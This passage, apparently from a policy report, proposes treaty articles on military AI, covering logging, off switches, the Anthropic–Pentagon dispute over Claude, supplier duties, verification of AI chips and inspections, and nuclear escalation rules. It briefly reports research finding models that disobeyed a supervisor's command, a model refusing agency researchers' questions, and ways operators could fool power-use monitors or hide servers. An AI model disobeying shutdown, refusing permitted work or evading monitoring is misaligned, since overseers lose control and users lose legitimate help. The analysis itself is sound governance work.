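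The record would contain the prompt, the model version, the answer, the evidence the officer opened, the time spent and the decision. If that came to 50 kilobytes per target, the records for the 13,000 strikes in Iran would have taken up 650 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Claude's government version already logs a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't read the scores, so a military network can keep such logs without showing them to the supplier. The main objection is that logs could be used to convict people. Commanders might therefore ask sensitive questions on a machine that keeps no logs, so the treaty should treat unrecorded advice from a model as a breach in itself.

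The off switch has to work from outside the model, by cutting its connection to weapons or networks, because Xu and colleagues found models that disobeyed a supervisor's command. Only the armed force should control the switch. Staff also have to be able to carry on without the system, or nobody will dare to switch it off. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude from its systems, it allowed 180 days. Replacing a supplier differs from an emergency shutdown, but the figure suggests how quickly a headquarters comes to depend on a model.

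### The dispute over Claude

Companies have tried to set their own limits on military use, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far such efforts can go.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military users were looser than its public ones. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026, a day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business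 with it.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's position was that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

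The Pentagon argued that an elected government and its commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that no vendor should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had proposed in one meeting that officials phone the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. The argument against a vendor veto is strong, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's permission. The concern about interference fared badly in court, where Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a deployed model.

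Two courts have since reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused the procurement statute it relied on. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). The rulings are compatible because the California case depended partly on a definition that requires sabotage or a similar hostile purpose. The appeals majority found that their statute requires no bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), and the dissenting judge disagreed on this point.

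ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a model designed to refuse certain tasks. As part of its evidence, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the California court discounted because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

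For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while other federal agencies are free to use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have ruled on the request by early December.

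### Company terms or a duty on the state?

Company terms have advantages. A developer can write them in a week, knows its model's weaknesses better than any diplomat, and can refuse a use that the law does not yet cover. Other suppliers have limits too. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei had earlier dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's first deal as "safety theater". Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the contracts and how the Pentagon applies them.

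But the strength of these limits depends on the company's bargaining position. Anthropic could neither enforce its terms technically nor see whether the Pentagon followed them. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Even if a company insists on its limits, they bind only its own customers, so an American developer's terms don't restrict a Chinese army that uses a Chinese model.

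A duty on the state would avoid most of these problems. It would also answer the Pentagon's best argument, because the limit would come from a government that had consented to it. The duty might even take effect through the Pentagon's own contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. If the United States ratified the treaty and passed the necessary legislation, the uses in Article 2 would become unlawful, and the clause would exclude them for every supplier.

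> Article 4. Each party shall ensure that companies supplying covered systems disclose known faults and test results to the armed forces using those systems, report new faults promptly, and keep no hidden means of altering or disabling a system in use. No party shall require a company to assist in an act that this treaty forbids, or punish it for refusing.

The duty has to bind everyone in the supply chain. Claude came to the Pentagon through partner platforms, so a rule that bound only the developer would miss the firm that connected the model to a targeting system and wrote the model's instructions. Chesterman points out that a few private companies decide what the most advanced models can do and when to release them, but states still have formidable powers over those companies. Article 4 depends on states using those powers against their own suppliers, which a government in a hurry to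 buy may not do.

The last sentence would have protected Anthropic's refusal to support autonomous warfare, to the extent that Article 2 forbids such warfare, but not its refusal to support domestic surveillance. Domestic surveillance is a matter for human rights law and national legislation, and rival governments are unlikely to accept rules on it in a treaty on the use of force.

A state duty also has a weakness that company terms don't, because a government that wants to break the rule is also the one enforcing it. Companies should therefore stay free to set stricter terms, and governments should stay free to buy from other suppliers.

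### Sales and free downloads

Most countries will buy these systems from abroad. On 27 November Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven, worth an estimated $300 million, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Its defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces and that Poland would hold all the keys. The newsletter objects that this doesn't settle who writes and updates the software, and that nobody has published what Poland may audit. Under Article 3 Poland would have to test the system itself, so it would need a right to do so:

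> Article 5. A party that allows the export of a covered system, or remote access to one, shall ensure that the buyer receives the test results and may run its own tests. It shall not allow either if it knows that the buyer would use the system for an act this treaty forbids.

The Arms Trade Treaty applies a similar knowledge test to transfers of tanks and missiles that would be used in genocide or grave war crimes. A treaty on military AI would need to mention remote access because a buyer may rent a model on a foreign server and never receive a copy. Negotiators might also consider banning sales to states outside the treaty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for some chemicals. That would be effective if the main suppliers had joined, but if the United States and China stayed out, the only effect would be that members' companies lost some customers.

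Buyers also have some power. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, see Washington's restrictions on the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that supply-chain law is becoming an important tool for dealing with AI risks. Governments that can exclude a model because of its origin could also exclude one whose supplier won't share test results.

Export rules don't help with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms forbade military use at the time, but the company had no way to stop the researchers.

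It makes more sense to put the whole burden on the user than to ban the release of powerful weights, which would hurt universities and small companies and wouldn't remove the copies already on people's computers. An armed force that downloads a model would take over the supplier's duties, including the search for faults, and couldn't excuse a failure by saying that the developer had offered no guarantee. Open weights make joint tests between rivals easier, but they also let an enemy practise attacks on the model. The treaty could do little about non-state armed groups beyond requiring governments to criminalise the forbidden acts.

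### Joining, changing and leaving

The rule on entry into force determines which countries can block the treaty by not ratifying it. If any thirty ratifications were enough, the treaty might take effect within two years, but without the most important military powers. If the rule required ratification by both the United States and China, either could keep the treaty from ever taking effect, as has happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

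The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 parties had joined, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. It took effect in 2005 without the United States. A treaty on military AI could set a similar threshold based on defence spending. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimated that the United States accounted for 37% of world military spending in 2024 and China for 12%. With a 55% threshold, the treaty could in theory take effect if either country stayed out, but not if both did. Without the United States, nearly every other large spender would have to join.

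Conditional membership may work better. The treaty would begin with thirty states, and any state could ratify on condition that named rivals did too. India could ratify now but be bound only once China and Pakistan were. Many members of the 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas did something similar by accepting the ban only towards other members. States that name one another could each end up waiting for the others, so the text should treat their conditions as met once all of them have ratified.

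Test methods and the list of items in a record should go into an annex that parties can change quickly. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, three members of the Chemical Weapons Convention proposed in October 2018 to add such nerve agents to its lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. That would be too slow for AI, since a developer may replace a model several times in twenty months. Under the main convention on safety at sea, a technical change takes effect unless more than a third of the parties object within a set time. An AI treaty could use the same rule, with ninety days for objections, and let an objecting state keep the old version for itself. That would reassure defence ministries that don't want other countries to outvote them. The scope and the bans should stay out of the annex, because states won't ratify a text whose core can change in three months.

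Review conferences would decide on changes to the core, meeting every two or three years rather than every five, as the CCW's do. The treaty should let a majority adopt the conferences' agendas. Otherwise a single member could block them, as Russia did in Geneva in November.

Reservations are statements by which a state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself. The Mine Ban Treaty allows none. This treaty should forbid them for Articles 1 and 2, since a single "national security" reservation would cover nearly everything the treaty is about. Türkiye's long statement in September suggests that some governments would then stay out or attach "interpretations" that come close to reservations. Reservations to the annex would do less damage.

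Withdrawal rules matter more for software than for most weapons. A country that leaves the Mine Ban Treaty still has to make or buy mines, whereas one that leaves an AI treaty could change its target-ranking system the same day. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a state gives six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. An AI treaty should keep the wartime rule and lengthen the notice to a year to give rivals time to react. Some states, especially those that expect to be attacked, would refuse to join a treaty that takes so long to leave. They could use the conditional membership, which would free them if a rival they had named withdrew first.

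## How could transparency be written in and checked?

A treaty could require states to publish their rules on military AI, declare their systems in confidence and open some of their records to inspectors. States could start publishing and declaring within a year, but inspection is much harder. Methods now in development may eventually detect a secret training run on thousands of chips, but an armed force can adapt and run a model on a single server. So checks on military use would have to rely mainly on the armed force's own records, and on people willing to report when those records are false.

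### Publishing, declaring and inspecting

> Article 6. Each party shall publish its rules on covered systems, including who may approve their use and how it reviews, tests and investigates them. Each year it shall publish how many systems it reviewed and how many it rejected or restricted.

A rival would learn very little from Article 6. The Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons. The yearly count is more sensitive because a sudden rise would suggest that new systems were about to enter service, but the treaty could let parties give a range. Parliaments and journalists can compare published rules with events, although the rules alone don't show whether officers follow them.

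The treaty should make the yearly report a legal duty. In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information on their laboratories every year, but the agreement was not legally binding, and for decades fewer than half of them did so.

> Article 7. Once a year, each party shall declare in confidence to the treaty's secretariat the tasks for which it uses covered systems and each system's model, supplier and last test date. Within thirty days it shall report any incident in which a covered system contributed to an unlawful or unintended attack. Every day it shall deposit a digital fingerprint of the records it keeps under Article 3.

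These reports are for learning and accountability; a warning to a rival in a crisis would need a much faster channel.

If the declaration revealed which open-weight model a headquarters used, an enemy could practise attacks on that model. This differs from the United States and the Soviet Union telling each other where their nuclear bases were, because a missile silo is still hard to destroy once the enemy knows its location, whereas an enemy can exploit a software weakness as soon as it finds one. The secretariat should therefore show other parties only the list of tasks. A state that distrusted the secretariat could encrypt the names of its models and hand over the key only during an investigation.

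The fingerprint is what programmers call a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. If an army deposited one hash a day for all its records, a rival wouldn't learn how many targets the army had considered. After a disputed strike, investigators could recompute the hash from that day's file to see whether anyone had altered the file since, though this wouldn't show whether the file was accurate when the hash was made. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar escrow for nuclear declarations.

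> Article 8. Inspectors may visit declared sites, compare records with their fingerprints and interview staff. Any party may demand an inspection of another site, and the inspection shall go ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote against it within a day. The host may shield secrets unrelated to this treaty. No party shall interfere with another's satellites or punish anyone for reporting a breach to the secretariat.

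The voting rule is close to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council has twelve hours to vote by the same majority to stop an inspection. Unlike the superintelligence draft, the rule gives no single state a veto.

Article 8 would reveal the most, because an inspector who reads a target record may learn how the armed force gathers intelligence. Past arms control inspections have limited such leaks. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. Fujimoto and Benz describe a harder case under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which worked because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only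 one.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable test. For target records, the nearest equivalent to a cover would be a reading room on the host's premises. The host would black out its intelligence sources, and the inspectors would take away only their findings.

### How inspectors would check a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to establish that declared AI work happened as declared, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that the state has no hidden data centres. All four checks have to be reliable, because a state could cheat by defeating any one of them.

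Owners would first register every advanced AI chip and its location. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unseen. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make them, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

Chips could also help prove their location. A server at a known place would send a signal to the chip and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers would narrow down the area. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the method would fail if the owner could extract that key.

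Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Security features inside a chip could log the software it runs and sign the log. This would provide the most complete information, but Baker and colleagues doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a determined government. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices, such as network taps that copy data passing between chips, avoid part of this problem because both sides can design and examine them together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking, but it is only a schematic design so far.

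Sensors could instead measure the electricity a chip uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it ran a small language model. A detector fitted only to these permitted activities flagged nearly all the hidden training in the test, usually within seconds. But if the operator has corrupted the recording of permitted work, the detector can miss training without any sign of a fault. The test also didn't include an operator who adapts to the detector.

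Inspectors would check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, retrain the model from the saved copy at the start of each, and see whether the result came close to the next saved copy. They would do this on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the inspecting side supplies and guards while the host controls what information leaves the room. The output could be as short as yes or no. Baker and colleagues think the same approach could confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer, which would help check target records.

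A physical limit on the connections between chips would reveal even less, because inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Engineers would split a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with only slow connections between them. Each group could still run a text model, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together, because that requires constantly exchanging data.

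People can reveal what monitoring equipment misses. In a formal whistleblower programme, employees would see some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly, so they could report false ones. Interviews might expose contradictions, and intelligence agencies would keep spying with or without a treaty. These methods work better against large projects. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributions to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would report it. For a team of five, the chance would be about 5%.

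The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each technical method would take to design and introduce, and what inspectors could learn from it about a military server that ranks targets.

| Method | Estimated time | What inspectors could learn about the server |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and counts on site | Under 1 year | How many chips it has, if the owner declared it |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | That it can't join a large training run |
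| Recorded patterns of power use | Under 2 years | Whether it is doing its usual permitted work |
| Timed signals to chips | 2–4 years | Roughly where it is |
| Repeating parts of declared work | 1–5 years | Whether a logged answer is genuine |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processors beside the chips | 2–5 years | Possibly which model it ran and on what data |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures, and they assume governments as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They add that access can often replace technology, since inspectors who are allowed to read the code have less need for a tamper-proof processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections and power monitoring as deployable now, and chips that count their own operations, proof of training and hardware off-switches as still needing research.

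### Thirty hours on one chip

At six operations per weight per fragment, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to audit their customers:

operations = peak speed × share of that speed used × seconds × number of chips

A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, ten thousand chips would need about 18 days to perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations. They would draw roughly 10 megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives about the same figure for the smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect.

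If an army trains the finished model further on 100 million fragments of its own reports, this needs about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one 150,000th of the original training. A single chip would take roughly 30 hours. But a model of this size needs more memory than one such chip usually has, so engineers would probably use an eight-chip server and finish in under four hours. At the same rate of power use, the server would draw about eight kilowatts, as much as an electric shower.

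Using the model takes even less computing, because it needs only about two operations per weight for each fragment. Processing 5,000 fragments for each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran would take 9.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. Chips often work less efficiently when running a model than when training one, but even at a tenth of the training speed, the eight-chip server would finish in about eight hours.

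The technical methods in the table would be very unlikely to find such a server if its owner had not declared it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that as the amount of computing that matters falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable. They report that the research group Epoch AI had traced most of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the facilities holding only 15% of them. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips working for months, and they concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

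Even a perfect power monitor on a declared server might show only that the chips were running a model rather than training one, not whether the model was ranking targets or drafting leave rosters. The draft articles don't restrict training anyway. Large-scale chip monitoring belongs in an agreement on the most powerful models, while a treaty on military use should focus on the records.

Suppose a missile hits a school. The council asks for that day's records, and investigators recompute the file's fingerprint to confirm that nobody has edited it. They see which evidence the officer opened and for how long. They also rerun the logged prompt on a trusted machine to check that the model gives the logged answer. If the file has no entry for the strike, the state will say that no software was involved. Article 3 should therefore require an entry for every strike, stating whether a covered system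 proposed or checked the target. Satellites can detect many strikes, so investigators would notice if many were missing from the records.

A state could still write false records and order its officers to keep quiet. If investigators examined 5% of strikes at random and recognised every false record among them, they would have just over a one-in-three chance of finding at least one of eight false records. That is about the level that removed the incentive to cheat in the simplest version of the earlier game. Few states would allow such checks during a war, so most of the sampling would have to wait until the fighting ended.

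### What inspectors could count in other treaties

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier security agreements and concludes that verification was essential. How well verification worked depended partly on whether inspectors had something to count.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts nuclear material. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can't be copied. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up about 140 gigabytes and can be copied onto a cheap drive. Even with physical material to count, the agency needed time to build its inspection system. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the agency's template for inspection agreements came thirteen years after its founding. Inspectors also failed to find a secret nuclear programme in Iran, which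 an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002.

Chemical inspections are a closer match, because ordinary companies use many of the same materials as weapon makers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed, according to Scher and colleagues. Members can also request inspections of suspected sites, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another government without proof is awkward, so governments would be reluctant to use Article 8 too.

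New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and they worked well technically. They stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI treaty could also lose its inspections over a dispute unrelated to AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a large weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it feared inspections would expose its companies' secrets. Military AI resembles biological weapons more than nuclear ones, since a small team can work in an ordinary building with equipment that has many innocent uses. People revealed both the Soviet programme and the Iranian one,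 which is the best argument for protecting informants in Article 8. The protection would be imperfect, because a government could prosecute an informant for revealing other secrets.

### Could the software keep the treaty itself?

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a way to reduce the need for intrusive monitoring. States would use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) designed to obey their users unless an instruction would break a chosen treaty. If an officer told such an agent to forge a rival's surrender, it would compare the order with the text of Article 2 and refuse. The article says this would be a "verifiable and self-executing commitment mechanism" if it proves technically and legally feasible.

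The legal part looks manageable. The agents would not become legal persons, and the state that deployed them would be responsible for what they did. The agents could interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, or the parties could write special rules and set up a tribunal for disputes.

The technical condition is much harder to meet. An agent can refuse only what it identifies as a breach. In the warehouse example, the model's file showed a rocket store, so a treaty-following version would have had no grounds to refuse. Its legal judgements might also vary between runs, as models' advice did in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Scale AI has marketed Defense Llama as trained on data that includes humanitarian law, but such training does not guarantee that a model will refuse to help break that law. Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably make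 current systems refuse to violate international agreements after a few years of research, but that this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems.

A rival would also need proof that every copy in use was the treaty-following version and that no other model was doing the forbidden work on another server. Getting that proof would require the same inspections as before, including the search for hidden servers. States that distrust each other would have to inspect the software instead of the officer's conduct, so the commitment would not be self-executing between them.

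Armed forces would object that an enemy who learned what made the agent refuse could try to create those conditions, for example by marking a barracks as a hospital. The appeals court in the Claude case has accepted a similar worry as reasonable.

Simpler software could enforce part of the treaty more reliably than a language model because it would apply the same rule every time. It could keep the approval button locked until the officer had opened the evidence, though it couldn't make the officer think about it. It could also write the record automatically. Inspectors could test both functions in an afternoon with invented targets.

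### Responding to a suspected breach

> Article 9. A party that suspects another of a breach shall ask it for an explanation, which the other party shall give within fourteen days. If doubt remains, the council may order an investigation, ask the accused party to pause its use of the system concerned, and suspend that party's rights under this treaty. The accused party shall have no vote. Refusing to cooperate is itself a breach.

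Baker and colleagues suggest a similar series of steps, each more burdensome than the one before. The series should start gently because many suspicions will be mistaken. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 1,000 chips produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 2,700 a day. The request for an explanation should be private, as such requests were in the Standing Consultative Commission.

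If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, investigators would concentrate on one headquarters, interview more of its staff and check a larger sample of its records. They might then ask to see unredacted records. Inspectors from neutral countries would make this easier to accept, though they would lack the intelligence resources of the major powers.

Investigators also have to work out whether the state or its supplier is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported the problem. A ministry that promptly reports a fault its supplier concealed is probably not part of the deception, whereas one that knew and kept silent probably is.

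Pausing a system can prevent further harm while the investigation continues. For large AI projects, Baker and colleagues consider switching off whole clusters in extreme cases. A military treaty should require pausing only the targeting system, because the same data centre may also run software for hospitals or payroll. A state at war would probably refuse even that unless its enemy paused too. The council couldn't force the state to comply, but the refusal would count against that state.

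Penalties are the weakest step. The IAEA reports serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China could each veto action against themselves. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention acted without the Council in 2021, suspending Syria's voting rights after it used chemical weapons. An AI treaty could also ban the sale of covered systems and updates to the offender. That would hurt a country that rents its models from abroad much more than the United States or China.

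Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach can entitle other parties to suspend all or part of a treaty. If the treaty is of a humanitarian character, they may not suspend the provisions that protect people. The treaty should state that this exception covers Article 2. A party could then stop sharing its declarations with a state that had cheated, but its own officers would still have to examine the evidence before approving a strike.

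## How could escalation control be written in?

A treaty could ban automatic nuclear launches, slow some first strikes and oblige governments to answer each other's questions in a crisis. The Cold War left working models for most of these rules. The weakest point is the briefing that a leader reads before deciding, because nuclear powers have promised that a human will decide but have promised much less about what software may contribute to that briefing.

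### What the nuclear powers have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A few months later, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan noted in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nobody yet knew how the two governments would put this into practice.

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it demanded human control and oversight of whole nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them, in the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. These systems include the networks that carry orders to missile crews, and usually the warning sensors and the software that sorts their data. The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they keep this control.

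The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

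The American, British and French votes look odd because these three governments had promised much the same thing in a joint paper in 2022, and the resolution cites their pledges. They had committed to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

Their official reasons are hard to establish. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that nuclear-armed states objected to vague language that could restrict military development, but a Russian news site is a weak source for Western motives. The resolution's text makes the objection plausible. A launch decision is a single act, but a command system contains many computers, and the resolution doesn't define how much control over them is enough. It also treats human control as a stopgap until the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a framing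 that nuclear powers often resist. Publishing the policies could also show an enemy where the software is used.

France and Britain did not oppose or abstain on the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI, adopted the same day, so they apparently did not object to the UN discussing the subject. The United States opposed both resolutions. The votes suggest that the three governments would sign a narrow rule about the launch decision more readily than a broad one about the system, but they don't show that any of the three wants to automate a launch.

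The Assembly put the subject on its 2026 agenda, but as of early December no new vote result seems to be public. Meanwhile, governments have repeated the narrow promise. India told the First Committee in October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). It also offered to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date and made no arms control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of those weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states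 stayed away from that conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### The briefing before the decision

Suppose a satellite detects heat near a missile base. A classifier labels it a launch, and a second program combines that label with radar tracks. A language model then writes a five-sentence summary, and another drafts three responses. The president reads one page and picks a response. Nobody has looked at the satellite picture, but the government has kept the Biden–Xi promise because a human made the decision.

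The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which grew out of talks among experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council, describes how officials who brief a leader would use AI to gather information quickly even if every state kept it out of the launch command. Treasury Secretary Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding leaves the same gap. He told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). A model that only writes the briefing isn't autonomous in that sense, so this limit wouldn't cover it.

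The 2022 promise is better on this point because it covers "informing" the decision. But an officer who forwards a model's summary without reading the evidence is also involved in informing the president. Su and colleagues therefore want states to move beyond "human in the loop" and decide how much control is necessary and which kinds of AI should stay out of nuclear systems.

A ban on generative AI anywhere in the chain would go too far. No government could certify, for example, that none of its analysts had cited a newspaper article translated by a model months earlier. The ban would also give up a possible benefit, since faster analysis can leave a person more time to think. The Future of Life Institute instead proposes an air gap, with no electronic connection from the warning and advice software to the launch command. This would prevent a faulty model from sending the launch order itself,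 but the model could still mislead the person who has the authority to send it.

The institute also proposes a second source of information wherever AI helps to detect threats. American warning officers already look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radars. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of five American missiles, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and the radars had not confirmed any. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

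A treaty could turn this practice into a duty:

> Article 10. No party shall let software launch a nuclear weapon or order its launch, including in retaliation. No one shall order a launch in response to a warning before receiving evidence from at least two kinds of sensor, in a form that no generative model has written or altered. Every briefing shall mark the parts that a model produced.

The words "including in retaliation" matter because some strategists see automatic retaliation as a deterrent. An enemy would know that killing the leadership would not stop the missiles from being launched. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. By most accounts, if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it gave launch authority to officers in a bunker. Because those officers still had to decide whether to launch, Perimeter would comply with the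 first sentence of Article 10, but a version that fired on its own would not. Britain gets a similar deterrent without software, through letters that each prime minister writes to the submarine commanders, who open them if the government has been destroyed.

No inspector will get inside a nuclear command system, so compliance with Article 10 would depend mostly on self-interest. That self-interest is stronger here than for target lists, because a government that launches on a false alarm risks its own destruction.

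### Fifteen minutes before a first strike

A treaty would have to list the acts it prohibits. A rule against "escalatory acts" would be too vague to follow, since states would argue over which acts counted.

> Article 11. If a covered system has proposed an attack or contributed to the warning behind it, a party shall not attack a state it is not already fighting, or any state's nuclear forces, warning sensors or nuclear command systems, until two authorised people have examined the underlying evidence for at least fifteen minutes. This does not apply to shooting down incoming weapons, returning fire, or responding to missiles in flight that two kinds of sensor have confirmed.

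A "covered system" is still any AI that falls under Article 1. Three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France, have already accepted the principle behind the wait. In their 2022 paper, they endorsed procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" and consider their options in a crisis, but they didn't specify a number of minutes.

The exception for missiles in flight is large. A long-range missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take half that or less. After officers have detected and assessed the launch, a president might have under ten minutes to decide. A fifteen-minute wait would therefore often rule out launching before the enemy's missiles landed. The United States and Russia both keep that option and wouldn't give it up in a treaty about AI. Article 11 would slow a mistaken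 first strike, but in the last minutes of a nuclear alarm only Article 10 would apply.

Governments could gain far more time by taking missiles off high alert, for example by storing the warheads separately. India has sponsored a UN resolution supporting such steps since 1998. These steps would help against any false alarm, whether or not software caused it, but the largest nuclear powers have not agreed to them.

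### Keeping out of each other's command systems

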